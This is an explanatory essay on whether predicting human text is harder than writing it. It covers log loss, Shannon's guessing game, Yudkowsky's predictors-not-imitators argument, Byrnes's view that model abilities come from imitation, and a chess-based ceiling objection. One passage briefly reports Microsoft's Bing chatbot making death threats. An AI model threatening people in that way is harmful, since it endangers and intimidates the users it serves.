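# Is predicting a writer harder than being that writer?

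## How a text predictor is trained, and what imitating a writer means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as text predictors. Developers train them on a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, to predict each next word from the words before it. Some people who study these systems argue that predicting an author is harder than being that author, because the predictor must foresee what the author simply knew, looked up or got wrong. Others reply that producing plausible text takes only imitation, or that the comparison depends on how limited the predictor is.

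To write the sentence "There is no reverse on a motorcycle," the author needed one fact about motorcycles and a reason to mention it. A reader who has seen only "There is no" and has to name the next word can't use that fact yet, because nothing shows that the subject is vehicles. The reader has to rely on a sense of how English sentences continue and what people tend to write about. Three words later, at "There is no reverse on a", the fact becomes very useful. A reader who knows which vehicles lack a reverse gear can nearly name the last word, while one who doesn't has to choose from a long list of machines.

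The example comes from *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon had a person guess the passage letter by letter, trying again after each wrong guess. The guesser got 79 of the 102 letters and spaces on the first try. The R of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the V took 17. The M of "motorcycle" took seven, and the next four letters took one each.

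### Tokens and log loss

According to Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, developers now train language models essentially to succeed at Shannon's game. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model predicts these instead of letters. Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, report that a token averages four to five characters and that a large model's vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. The predictor's only input is the context, which is the text before the token it is predicting.

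For each context the model returns a probability distribution: a number for every token in the vocabulary, all of them adding up to one. After "The Earth revolves around the", an example from Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words almost none. The training text contains the token that actually came next, so scoring the model means looking up the probability it gave to that token. The score is the log loss:

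loss = −log₂ p(actual next token | context)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.1 it is about 3.3 bits, and at 0.01 it is about 6.6. A model that gave those three probabilities to three successive tokens would have a total loss of about 11 bits, or 3.7 per token. Training computes this average over many passages, changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower it, and repeats. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they call a model with no other training a base model.

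Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the total is also the smallest number of bits in which someone with access to the model could store the text and later recover it exactly. Predicting the text better is therefore equivalent to compressing it better.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the writer wrote. The model gets no credit for giving probability to a sensible synonym, and doing so leaves less for the actual token. The loss grows without bound as the probability of the actual token approaches zero, so confident mistakes add the most to it.

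### The loss that remains

Even an ideal predictor, one that gives each token exactly the probability the context warrants, would have a loss above zero. Kong and colleagues give the example "Yesterday, the weather was", which might continue with "nice" or "bad". Say that "nice" follows 70% of the time and "bad" 30%. A predictor that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. An overconfident one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has a lower loss when "nice" comes up, but its loss on "bad" is 4.3 bits, so its average is 1.35. An even split averages 1 bit.

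That minimum is the conditional entropy of the next token, which measures how uncertain the next token is given the context. Chedid therefore judges a predictor by its excess loss, which is how much higher its loss is than that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities. The overconfident weather predictor has an excess loss of 0.47 bits.

The minimum depends on what information the predictor has. The person who wrote the sentence about yesterday's weather had been outside and had no doubt about the next word. What that person saw is a hidden fact, meaning one that shaped the text but doesn't appear in the context. Hidden facts are common in language. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes conversation as taking place in a situation that speaker and listener share, so the speaker leaves out whatever the situation already makes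 clear. Someone who later reads a transcript has only the words. An ideal predictor would assign a probability to each possible hidden fact and update these probabilities, called its belief state, with every new token.

More context usually makes text easier to predict. Kong and colleagues describe friends who meet in a bar and order "a", where "beer" or "cocktail" is likely to follow. Without the bar as context, a predictor would also have to allow for a three-course menu. Shannon measured the effect for letters. With no preceding text, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18% of the time. With 100 preceding letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Scheibner and colleagues found that four language models were still getting better at predicting ordinary web text at about 10,000 characters of context. On poetry, their loss was higher and seemed to level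 off.

A model's probabilities also reflect its uncertainty fairly accurately. They imply an expected loss, which can be compared with the model's actual loss. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that the actual loss exceeded the expected loss by no more than 4% at every context length from sixteen tokens to a hundred kilobytes. A model can pass this test and still be far from ideal. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, has an expected loss that matches the actual loss, but a forecaster with a barometer will predict better.

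The loss of a real model is thus a mixture of what the context leaves open and what the model has failed to learn. Williamson gives the usual formula for the way loss falls as models grow:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. The last two terms shrink as N and D increase, but L∞, the entropy of the text itself, does not. Nobody can read its value directly off a trained model, though recent results suggest that models' loss was still well above it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the average log loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, that loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022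 through 2025.

### Making a predictor write

A text predictor can write by sampling. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats. This process gives a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, as *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) sets out formally, so we can compare the model's whole output with the source it learned from.

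Williamson reprints samples from a small model trained on Shakespeare, each continuing the words "to be or not". After 200 steps of training, the continuation is close to random letters. After 1,000 steps, it is mostly English words and includes a speaker called Coriolanus, but it makes no sense. At step 2,400, it begins "To be or not to be some of you shall know", which at least sounds like a play.

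Predicting a writer, as log loss measures it, means giving high probability to the particular token that the writer wrote next, while plausible generation means producing text that someone could have written, whether or not anyone did. A line that Shakespeare never wrote can be good sampled text, but it would be a poor prediction of what he wrote. A program that always finished a sentence about the weather with "nice" would produce a believable sentence every time, but its log loss would be infinite the first time a writer put "bad". The difference is larger when the writer had private information. Anyone can invent a believable entry for a diary in which the owner records their weight each morning, but getting today's figure right takes knowledge of that person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* bases its argument on this difference.

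Predicting the author of a mathematical proof can be much the same as writing a correct proof. Williamson hides one token in a proof from a graduate geometry textbook. From the paragraph alone, a mathematician can tell that the token must be a symbol for a point, but can't be sure which one. With the previous page and some knowledge of geometry, the same reader can be almost certain, because hardly any other token would make sense there. Williamson concludes that a system that predicts very well must have some sort of understanding.

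### Two senses of imitation

"Imitation" can mean producing text like a person's, or producing it by the same steps the person takes. A pupil who finishes "36 + 59 =" may add the units, carry the one and write 95. A program could match the pupil's answers on every such exercise, including the mistakes, by a quite different method. Its log loss would be the same as if it had used the pupil's method, because log loss depends only on the probabilities the program outputs.

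Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander argues that, likewise, the training task doesn't determine what goes on inside the model. One of his examples is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The model tracks its position along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons. A typist wouldn't recognise this method as their own, but Alexander adds that the brain cells people use to track location seem to use structures about as strange.

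Researchers in robotics and game playing have long used a form of imitation called behavioural cloning. They record what a demonstrator did in each situation, such as how far a driver turned the wheel at each bend, and train a model to predict those actions. The model then performs the actions it predicts. Pretraining on text is behavioural cloning with the writer as the demonstrator and each token as an action.

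### What comes after pretraining

Most chatbot users never deal with a base model. Williamson compares one to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish as the part of the internet it learned from. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers several methods. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer can score well without resembling anything a human has written.

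In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. He credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. But in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

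### The human-ceiling argument

According to the human-ceiling argument, which began the debate, a model that learns from human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Its premises are that predicting what people write takes no more ability than people have, and that training gives a model only the abilities the task requires.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong about future versions of OpenAI's GPT models, describes an argument for such a limit that its author had heard. According to this argument, a model could do well in training simply by modelling the humans who wrote the internet. Knowledge that no human has would not help it, because that knowledge appears nowhere in the text. The same goes for skills: if a theorem is too hard for any human to prove, the text contains no proof for the model to predict, so training does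 not push it to find one.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, but first granted that the claim looks right on the surface, since a system that learns to predict what people do would seem able only to copy them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes a version of this argument as common, in which a predictor can become no more capable than the smartest people whose writing went into its training data.

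## The case that predicting a writer is the harder task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejects the first premise of the human-ceiling argument. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted in April 2023, he asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of every text on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this job is not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, and that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than a writer to foresee what that writer will put next.

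He concludes that training on log loss keeps favouring greater ability even after a model has reached the human level, and that a system that did very well at this task would probably not think the way people do. Either conclusion could be true without the other. A model could surpass people by thinking as they do with fewer mistakes, or it could use very strange methods and never reach their level.

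Both conclusions rest on the difference between predicting text and generating plausible text. Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first network can succeed with any typical sample, whereas a text predictor must predict the particular text that was written. Yudkowsky's extreme cases are lists of prime factors and of hashes (scrambled codes for pieces of text), which are easy to make up convincingly but far harder to predict. Most of his essay is about more ordinary writing.

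### Mistakes

A person can make a mistake without knowing anything about it, but predicting that mistake requires knowing what the person was trying to do and where they tend to go wrong.

Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever number it belongs to. The pupil has written 52 − 38 = 26 and 83 − 57 = 34, and the next problem is 74 − 29. The right answer is 45, but the pupil will write 55, because 9 − 4 is 5 and 7 − 2 is 5. A predictor who knows only correct arithmetic might give 55 a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 6.6 bits. One who has also worked out the pupil's rule from the two earlier answers might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. This second predictor knows the pupil's method as well as the correct one, which the pupil doesn't know.

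Yudkowsky imagines such a predictor as an actress playing the person. She would guess which errors the person was going to make and make them on stage. Even if she made all the same errors, she would not be as error-prone as her character. By the same reasoning, a language model that writes like a careless person is not necessarily careless itself.

The premise is that mistakes have causes that a predictor can learn. The pupil's wrong answers are systematic errors of this kind. Other mistakes are random errors, such as hitting the wrong key once in every few hundred strokes. Even the best possible predictor can predict only how often these happen, and being cleverer than the writer doesn't help. The argument therefore applies only to systematic errors. For those, it supports both of Yudkowsky's conclusions, that ability beyond the writer's lowers the loss and that a predictor that gets 55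 by comparing two methods has not reached it the way the pupil did.

### Facts the writer looked up

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor is writing a report on a patient who developed confusion and tremors on the third day in hospital. When the report reaches the patient's blood ammonia level, the next word will probably be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor has seen the result and writes it down, but a model predicting the report has to guess the result from the text so far, which means guessing what was going on inside the patient.

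Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, with the remaining 10% spread over other words. If the next word in the report is "elevated", the loss is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits. If it is "normal", as in their example, the loss is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. The doctor could put nearly all the probability on the right word, and so would have almost no loss either way.

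Training then adjusts the model. The network's last step computes a score for each token. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, the base of natural logarithms, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Differentiating the loss, in natural logarithms, gives a simple rule for how hard training pushes each score up or down:

push on a token's score = (1 if that token came next, otherwise 0) − the probability the model gave it

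| Actual next word | Loss | Push on "elevated" | Push on "normal" | Total push on other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "elevated" | 0.51 bits | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| "normal" | 2.32 bits | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |

The surprising outcome changes the model more, but the expected one changes it too, because 70% is still short of certainty. The training program works backwards from these scores through the whole network, changing each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) slightly to lower the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the effect as slightly weakening everything inside the model that pointed to "elevated". *What pretraining teaches* explains that whatever the model learns comes from a great many updates like this one, not from grammar lessons or tables of facts.

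Training on a single report changes the model very little, and training on a hundred similar reports might not change it much either. Suppose that 70 of them continue with "elevated" and the model already gives that word a probability of 0.70. Those 70 reports each push the word's score up by 0.30, and the other 30 each push it down by 0.70, so the two totals of 21 cancel. The model can then lower its loss further only by finding something in the reports that separates the 70 patients from the other 30.

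Medical knowledge can help a model predict the next word in a patient's notes. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly on entering hospital can develop confusion and tremors about three days later without any rise in ammonia. Liver failure can cause similar symptoms with high ammonia. If an earlier page mentions a bottle of whisky a day and a healthy liver, a model that has learned this pattern might raise its probability that the ammonia result is "normal" from 20% to 60%, which would cut its loss on that word from 2.32 bits to 0.74. Older programs called n-gram systems only count which words have followed the last two or three, so they would give every patient the same odds. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a very small network might never get past medical-sounding gibberish, but they expect a larger one, with enough training, to make certain diagnoses better than most doctors.

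The argument assumes that the context contains some evidence of the fact the writer observed. If the report has no clue to the ammonia level, the best prediction is how often each level occurs, and medical skill can't improve on it. But many texts offer some evidence. A scientist writing a results section copies numbers from a notebook, while a predictor has only the description of the experiment. A commenter on Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* observed that people who could fill in the results would not have needed to run the experiment. Yudkowsky makes the same point about news reporters, who write down what happened on a certain day, though perhaps nobody alive could have foreseen it from the opening paragraph.

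These cases most clearly support the conclusion about reward, since the text records things that no person could have worked out in advance. They are weaker evidence of how a model would think, because a senior doctor who guessed the ammonia level from the symptoms would be doing much the same job as the model, quite possibly in much the same way.

In the ammonia example, the relevant medical knowledge is in textbooks. In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Daniel Reeves describes a variation, which he credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, where doctors are recording cases of a new disease that none of them understands. Patients who have farmed bats come in with a cough and later develop a fever. A weak model may predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". Reeves argues that to keep improving, a model would eventually have to form something like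 a theory of the disease, which would also let it predict which medicine would help. The doctors don't have the knowledge that lowers the loss, so their understanding can't limit what the model learns from them. Reeves concludes only that there is no clear ceiling, not that language models are already smarter than people.

The writer in Nardo's own example is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish. Somebody typed the moves, but Stockfish chose them. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so a predictor that knew only the rules and spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 4.9 bits per move. A predictor that gave Stockfish's choice a probability of one half would have a loss of 1 bit. A model could keep lowering its loss by playing more like Stockfish, even after it played far better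 than the person who typed the moves. Anyone could then use the model as a chess engine by giving it the record of a game and playing whatever move it predicted next.

Nardo claims only that human authorship doesn't rule out a language model learning this. The model might still not learn it, because the network may not be able to contain a good chess engine. Nardo suggests thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard."

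### Exactly who is talking

Some of what people write depends only on who they are. Yudkowsky imagines someone who, when asked to make up random words, replies "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying this takes no skill, and any other nonsense would have been just as good an answer. He then imagines a mind that hears everything up to "ringa", has perhaps read all the speaker's social media posts, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. He says he isn't claiming that the models of the time could do this.

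If the mind gives "mongo" a 20 percent probability, its loss on the word is only 2.3 bits. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits if "mongo" were one of them. The 13-bit difference measures how much the mind knows about this speaker's taste in nonsense. The speaker could not have explained that taste, and would probably have done badly at predicting someone else's.

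Much of a predictor's work is finding out who is writing. Identifying one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A page that mentions a small town, an unusual job and a rare illness might supply that much. Most pages supply less, so a predictor has to assign probabilities to many possible authors and work out how each would continue. Training can also help if the training text included other things the same person wrote. Yudkowsky considers this inference noticeably harder than saying "mongo".

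This argument depends on how much a person's other writing reveals about the word they choose next. If a writer picked the last word by rolling dice, a complete biography would not help predict it. But people have favourite words, rhythms and jokes, and a predictor gains something from each one it detects. So the predictor is again rewarded for ability beyond the writer's, since the writer never had to detect these habits.

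### Text that took hours to write

People spend hours or days writing books, articles and computer programs that a model must predict one token at a time. The model computes the probabilities for each token in one pass through its layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so it can take no more sequential steps for a hard token than for an easy one. Yudkowsky put the number of steps for GPT-4 at "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". He notes that a person can write a rap battle in an hour, while log loss rewards a model for being able to predict it on the fly.

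A writer might begin with the insult in the last line and then spend most of the hour looking for an opening that sets it up and rhymes with it. Only the finished verse reaches the training text. To predict the opening well, a model would have to guess where the verse was heading without seeing the notes and crossings-out that led there. At each token it can reuse the results of earlier passes, but it can't go back and try a different opening to see whether the ending improves.

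Ilya Sutskever acknowledged this limit the month before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In the interview with Patel, he said that models were bad at reasoning through several steps in their heads but quite good at it when they could think out loud. In pretraining, a model cannot write down such steps for itself, so it has only the ones the writer included in the text.

This argument applies only where the writer's hours of work changed the next word. On much of a carefully drafted page they didn't, since most of the articles and prepositions would have been the same in a first draft. Where the work did matter, the argument is the most direct support for Yudkowsky's second conclusion. A model with a few hundred steps can't repeat an hour of drafting, so if it predicts the result, it must have found a shorter way. The argument is also relevant to the first conclusion, since training rewards a model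 for doing at once what takes a person an hour.

### Would such a predictor think like a person?

Yudkowsky's argument from the task to the model's inner workings has one more step. The task of predicting human text, he writes, is different from the task of being a human and harder than it, so it would be surprising if a model that learned to solve it ended up thinking as humans do. He adds that this would hold even if the training method resembled natural selection, which it doesn't. (His phrase for the claim that the task is harder, a "naked mathematical truth", drew objections, and he later clarified what he meant.)

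Yudkowsky argues against the view that the difficult part of predicting people is a general ability to be any person, with a simpler mechanism deciding which person to be at the moment. On that view, the model would say "mongo" much as the speaker does. He answers with an analogy to making stone tools. Someone who can predict how a flint will break understands stone from the outside, and is not mostly behaving like a flint with a little extra thought to decide which flint to be. The analogy is weaker for people, because one mind can predict another partly by asking what it would do in the same position. An experienced teacher might predict the pupil's 55 by briefly subtracting as the pupil does.

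Yudkowsky and Soares also use the board game Go to argue that training strengthens whatever works, whether or not a person ever thought of it. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind trained on a large library of human games and on games against itself, beat the human world champion in 2016, though sceptics could still say that it had only applied human skills more consistently. AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, learned without any human games and passed the best players after three days. However, both programs learned partly or wholly from winning and losing, and a model that predicts human text gets no such signal. The example therefore leaves open how much a model would discover when it is scored on how well it predicts text. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether language models will learn such patterns well enough to automate scientific progress.

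### Text as a trace of the world

Yudkowsky borrows one of his formulations from Sutskever, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow." Sutskever made the same point to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, in March 2023. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In a transcript of the conversation, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he also said that this process includes people's hopes, motivations and interactions, and that the network captures them in finer detail as its predictions become more accurate. His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product.

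To explain why better prediction requires more understanding, Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together to name the criminal, and the reader has to predict the name. A reader who thought ten suspects equally likely would have a loss of 3.3 bits, while one who had put the clues together and was 90% sure of the right name would have a loss of 0.15 bits. The novelist already knew the name. A predictor could also beat an even guess without solving the case, though, if it had learned how often the least suspicious guest turns out to be guilty.

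In his reply to Patel, Sutskever went beyond saying that the task is hard and suggested that a good enough model could answer as a person of great insight and wisdom would, even if no such person existed. The model would have learned from ordinary people how thoughts and ideas lead to behaviour, and it could work out what someone with much greater mental ability would do. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. His argument about extrapolation could hold even if predicting a person were no harder than being one.

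The essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by a writer who uses the name janus, had already described language models in a way that allows for this. In Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a language model determines how a text unfolds much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold, and any character in the text is distinct from the model that produces it. Alexander retells janus's story of a user who got a dumb answer to a question, asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and then got a smart answer. The model was first continuing a text about a question, and then a text about a very intelligent machine. Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulators" in his closing line. But janus agrees with him about the limit on what a predictor can learn from a dataset, and holds that it is set by "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the texts together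 imply, rather than by the ability of the best author.

For example, three diaries might separately record that a train left the city at nine, that it reached the coast at eleven, and that the line is 150 kilometres long. None of the three writers knew the train's average speed, but a reader of all three diaries can work out that it was 75 kilometres an hour and use it to predict a fourth diary by someone who got on halfway. A dataset of billions of pages must contain a great many facts like this.

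Whether a model would write such facts down is less clear. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) discusses janus's claim using the example of a model that has somehow worked out how to make AI systems reliably do what people want, a problem known as alignment. Given the words "The solution to alignment is:", the model would still be unlikely to continue with the solution, because it has also learned that people regard the problem as unsolved. The most likely continuation is something that a person without the answer would write.

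## The case that imitation is enough

Someone can accept everything Yudkowsky says about log loss and still call language models imitators. People who use the word usually mean one of three things: that a model can be useful without doing the hard part of prediction, that its abilities came from human examples, or that it can't write anything better than people do. These claims need separate tests, because a model could have learned everything from human examples and still produce a better proof than any of them contained.

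### Useful without the hard part

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that a perfect text predictor would have to be very smart, in a very weird way, but saw no reason to think that a real network would ever get that good, given the limits on its size and training data. Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky was answering the argument that training on human text limits models to human ability, not forecasting near-perfect prediction. The commenter replied that anyone who offers a series of very hard examples is assuming that models can get close to solving them, and has to show this if they want others to worry.

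The objection works well against lists of prime factors but is weaker against the blood ammonia example, where even ordinary medical knowledge helps. The commenter also said that the models of the time produced vaguely plausible text with many mistakes no human source would make. That no longer describes the best models, but the main point doesn't depend on it, because a model can be useful even when its predictions are far from perfect.

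The doctor's report shows why. The model had to guess the ammonia level in training, but a doctor who later uses it to draft a report will type the result in. The model only has to put it in a sensible sentence, which takes much less medical skill. In many everyday requests, the user likewise supplies the facts that a predictor would have had to infer, or doesn't mind which of many good answers comes back. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about a fox doesn't care what the fox is called, but if storytellers use a thousand names equally often, even an ideal predictor has a loss of about 10 bits on the name.

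The hard part matters again when the user wants the missing fact. A doctor who asks for the likely ammonia level before the test comes back wants a prediction, and so does a scientist who asks how an experiment will turn out. Text that is merely plausible would be of little use to either.

Log loss doesn't separate the tokens that users care about from the rest. Ward A, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A tester would check whether the model continues with "Kenya", but training scores "rainy" and "capital" the same way as "Kenya". If a model has a loss of 8 bits on "rainy" and 0.1 bits on "Kenya", cutting the loss on "rainy" to 7 bits lowers the total ten times as much as removing the entire loss on "Kenya". So a model can have a lot of room to improve as a predictor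 in places where no user would notice. Ward A concluded instead that tests built around human interests greatly underestimate these models, and that they became good at what people care about as a by-product of predicting everything else.

People are useful despite being poor at next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* compared people with Fairseq-125M, a 12-layer model of roughly the size and quality of OpenAI's first GPT. The people did worse both at naming the next token and on perplexity, which is calculated from the average log loss. This fits Yudkowsky's remark in the comments that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". But a small, early model had passed the human level at prediction while it was still far behind people at almost everything else, so beating people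 at the training task is a poor sign of general ability.

Small errors in prediction might still ruin a long text. One commenter sets out an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that it gets n tokens in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 100-token answer has no errors about 37% of the time. Halving e to 0.5% only doubles the length, to 200 tokens, for the same odds. After its first error, the model is also continuing a text unlike those it learned from. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Another commenter replied that models writing out their reasoning were already correcting some of their own errors, and current models do this routinely when they write software. The remaining point is that continuing one's own text is a different skill from continuing other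 people's, and log loss measures only the second.

A commenter who works in biology defended "imitator" as the more useful word for guessing what a model will get right. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a model can write code for an obscure variant of an algorithm. Thinking of the model as an imitator suggests that it is more likely to fail the further the variant is from code on the internet, while knowing that it predicts tokens doesn't help. Another user objected that people who think this way won't expect superhuman abilities. Someone then suggested that "GPT can imitate you at your best" was closer to the truth, and denied that this was an upper limit.

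The rule about unusual algorithms was a reasonable guess in 2023 but is a worse one for current models, which often write working code for specifications that nobody has published. But developers now also train models on programs that a computer can test, so part of that improvement may not come from imitation.

### Where the ability came from

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of future AI systems, argues that most of a language model's ability comes from imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he imagines an AI that outputs "blah" as part of a skilful plan. Random output would almost never form such a plan, so something must explain why the AI produced it. For current language models, Byrnes says, 99% of the explanation is that people would write "blah" in similar circumstances. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that learns by trial and reward,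 as he thinks brains do. For that AI, the explanation would be that "blah" served a goal it had acquired from its rewards.

He says pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" itself in that context. The model uses the same probabilities to predict what someone else will write and to choose what it writes next.

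Brains have no such shortcut, according to Byrnes. A person listening to a friend predicts sounds, while a person speaking sends commands to the muscles of the mouth and larynx, and there is no simple way to turn one into the other. In his view, people copy each other because they want to, consciously or not, and those wants come from the brain's reward signals. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model has no such preference and learns to continue both people's text.

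To explain the 99%, Byrnes imagines asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guesses how likely it would be to give a correct one after each stage of training. The probabilities below are his, and the other columns are calculated from them. The gain from each stage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that stage multiplied the probability.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Average attempts per correct proof | Gain from this stage |
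|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 1,000 | 156 bits |
| After reinforcement learning on ratings by people or by AI | 1% | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 30% | about 3 | 4.9 bits |

The gains add up to about 164 bits, and pretraining accounts for 95% of them. The figures are too rough for the difference between 95% and 99% to matter.

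For a user who needs proofs, the later stages in the same table turn a nearly useless system into a useful one, because the success rate rises from one in 1,000 after pretraining to nearly one in three at the end. Byrnes instead measures how much each stage narrows the range of things the model might write. By that measure, going from gibberish to a rare correct proof is a much larger change than going from a rare correct proof to a frequent one.

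Pretraining's share also depends on where the count starts. An untrained network can't spell, so much of the 156 bits came from learning English and mathematical notation. If the comparison started instead from a fluent writer who knew no mathematics and had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ of producing the proof, pretraining's share would be about 74%. The example supports "mostly" better than it supports "99%", and only if the guesses are about right.

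Byrnes also argues that later training changes a model relatively little, so it favours some of the behaviour patterns that pretraining created over others and doesn't build new ones from scratch. Reinforcement learning on ratings takes vastly less computation than pretraining, and developers sometimes add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes more, but as he understands it, most of that computation goes into producing attempts and relatively little into updating the model. This is suggestive, though a small change to a model's parameters can sometimes change its behaviour a lot.

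He cautions that the rule might stop holding if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He adds that a model may extend what it learned in ways no person would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and that the training text isn't a straightforward record of human behaviour, since much of it is fiction or data dumps. He still thinks imitative learning is the right place to start in explaining what these models can do.

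In February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), he wrote that language models get their impressive abilities "almost entirely" from imitative learning. He acknowledged that this isn't obvious and cited three 2025 papers in support. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers from before that growth may soon be out of date. Jared Kaplan's statement that reinforcement learning taught models to solve science problems and write code is also hard to reconcile with "almost entirely". The disagreement is partly about the evidence and partly about which column of the table to read.

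Even if Byrnes is right about where the ability comes from, that doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim about reward. Training may have settled on a model that writes "95" after "36 + 59 =" because people do, and log loss may still keep rewarding improvement past the human level.

The two do disagree about how a model thinks. Byrnes says that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the human-like behaviour the model learns. In the 2026 post he links to Yudkowsky's essay as a counterargument more pessimistic than his own view, and says he doesn't buy it. But his reasons concern where the model's ability came from, and a model could learn entirely from human answers and reach those answers by a method no person uses.

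### The chess player's ceiling

On 9 April 2023, a day after Yudkowsky posted *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called titotal imagined training an advanced GPT on every recorded human chess game, leaving out games played by computers or by people who cheated with one. To predict the moves, the model would have to capture the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, at his best. Titotal wrote that this would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but that the model would be learning to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it.

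If a perfect predictor draws its moves from the probabilities it predicts, it will win exactly as often as the human player, because it gives each move the same probability that the player does. If Carlsen overlooks a certain winning sacrifice nine times out of ten, the program will fail to play it just as often, even if the network has computed that the sacrifice wins. This limit applies only to the moves the program plays, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that good prediction takes more than the player's own ability, just as the actress in his example knows better than the character whose mistakes she performs.

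The ceiling also comes from the choice of training games. If titotal had left in the games played by computers, as in Nardo's Stockfish example, the same training would have pushed the model towards playing like an engine.

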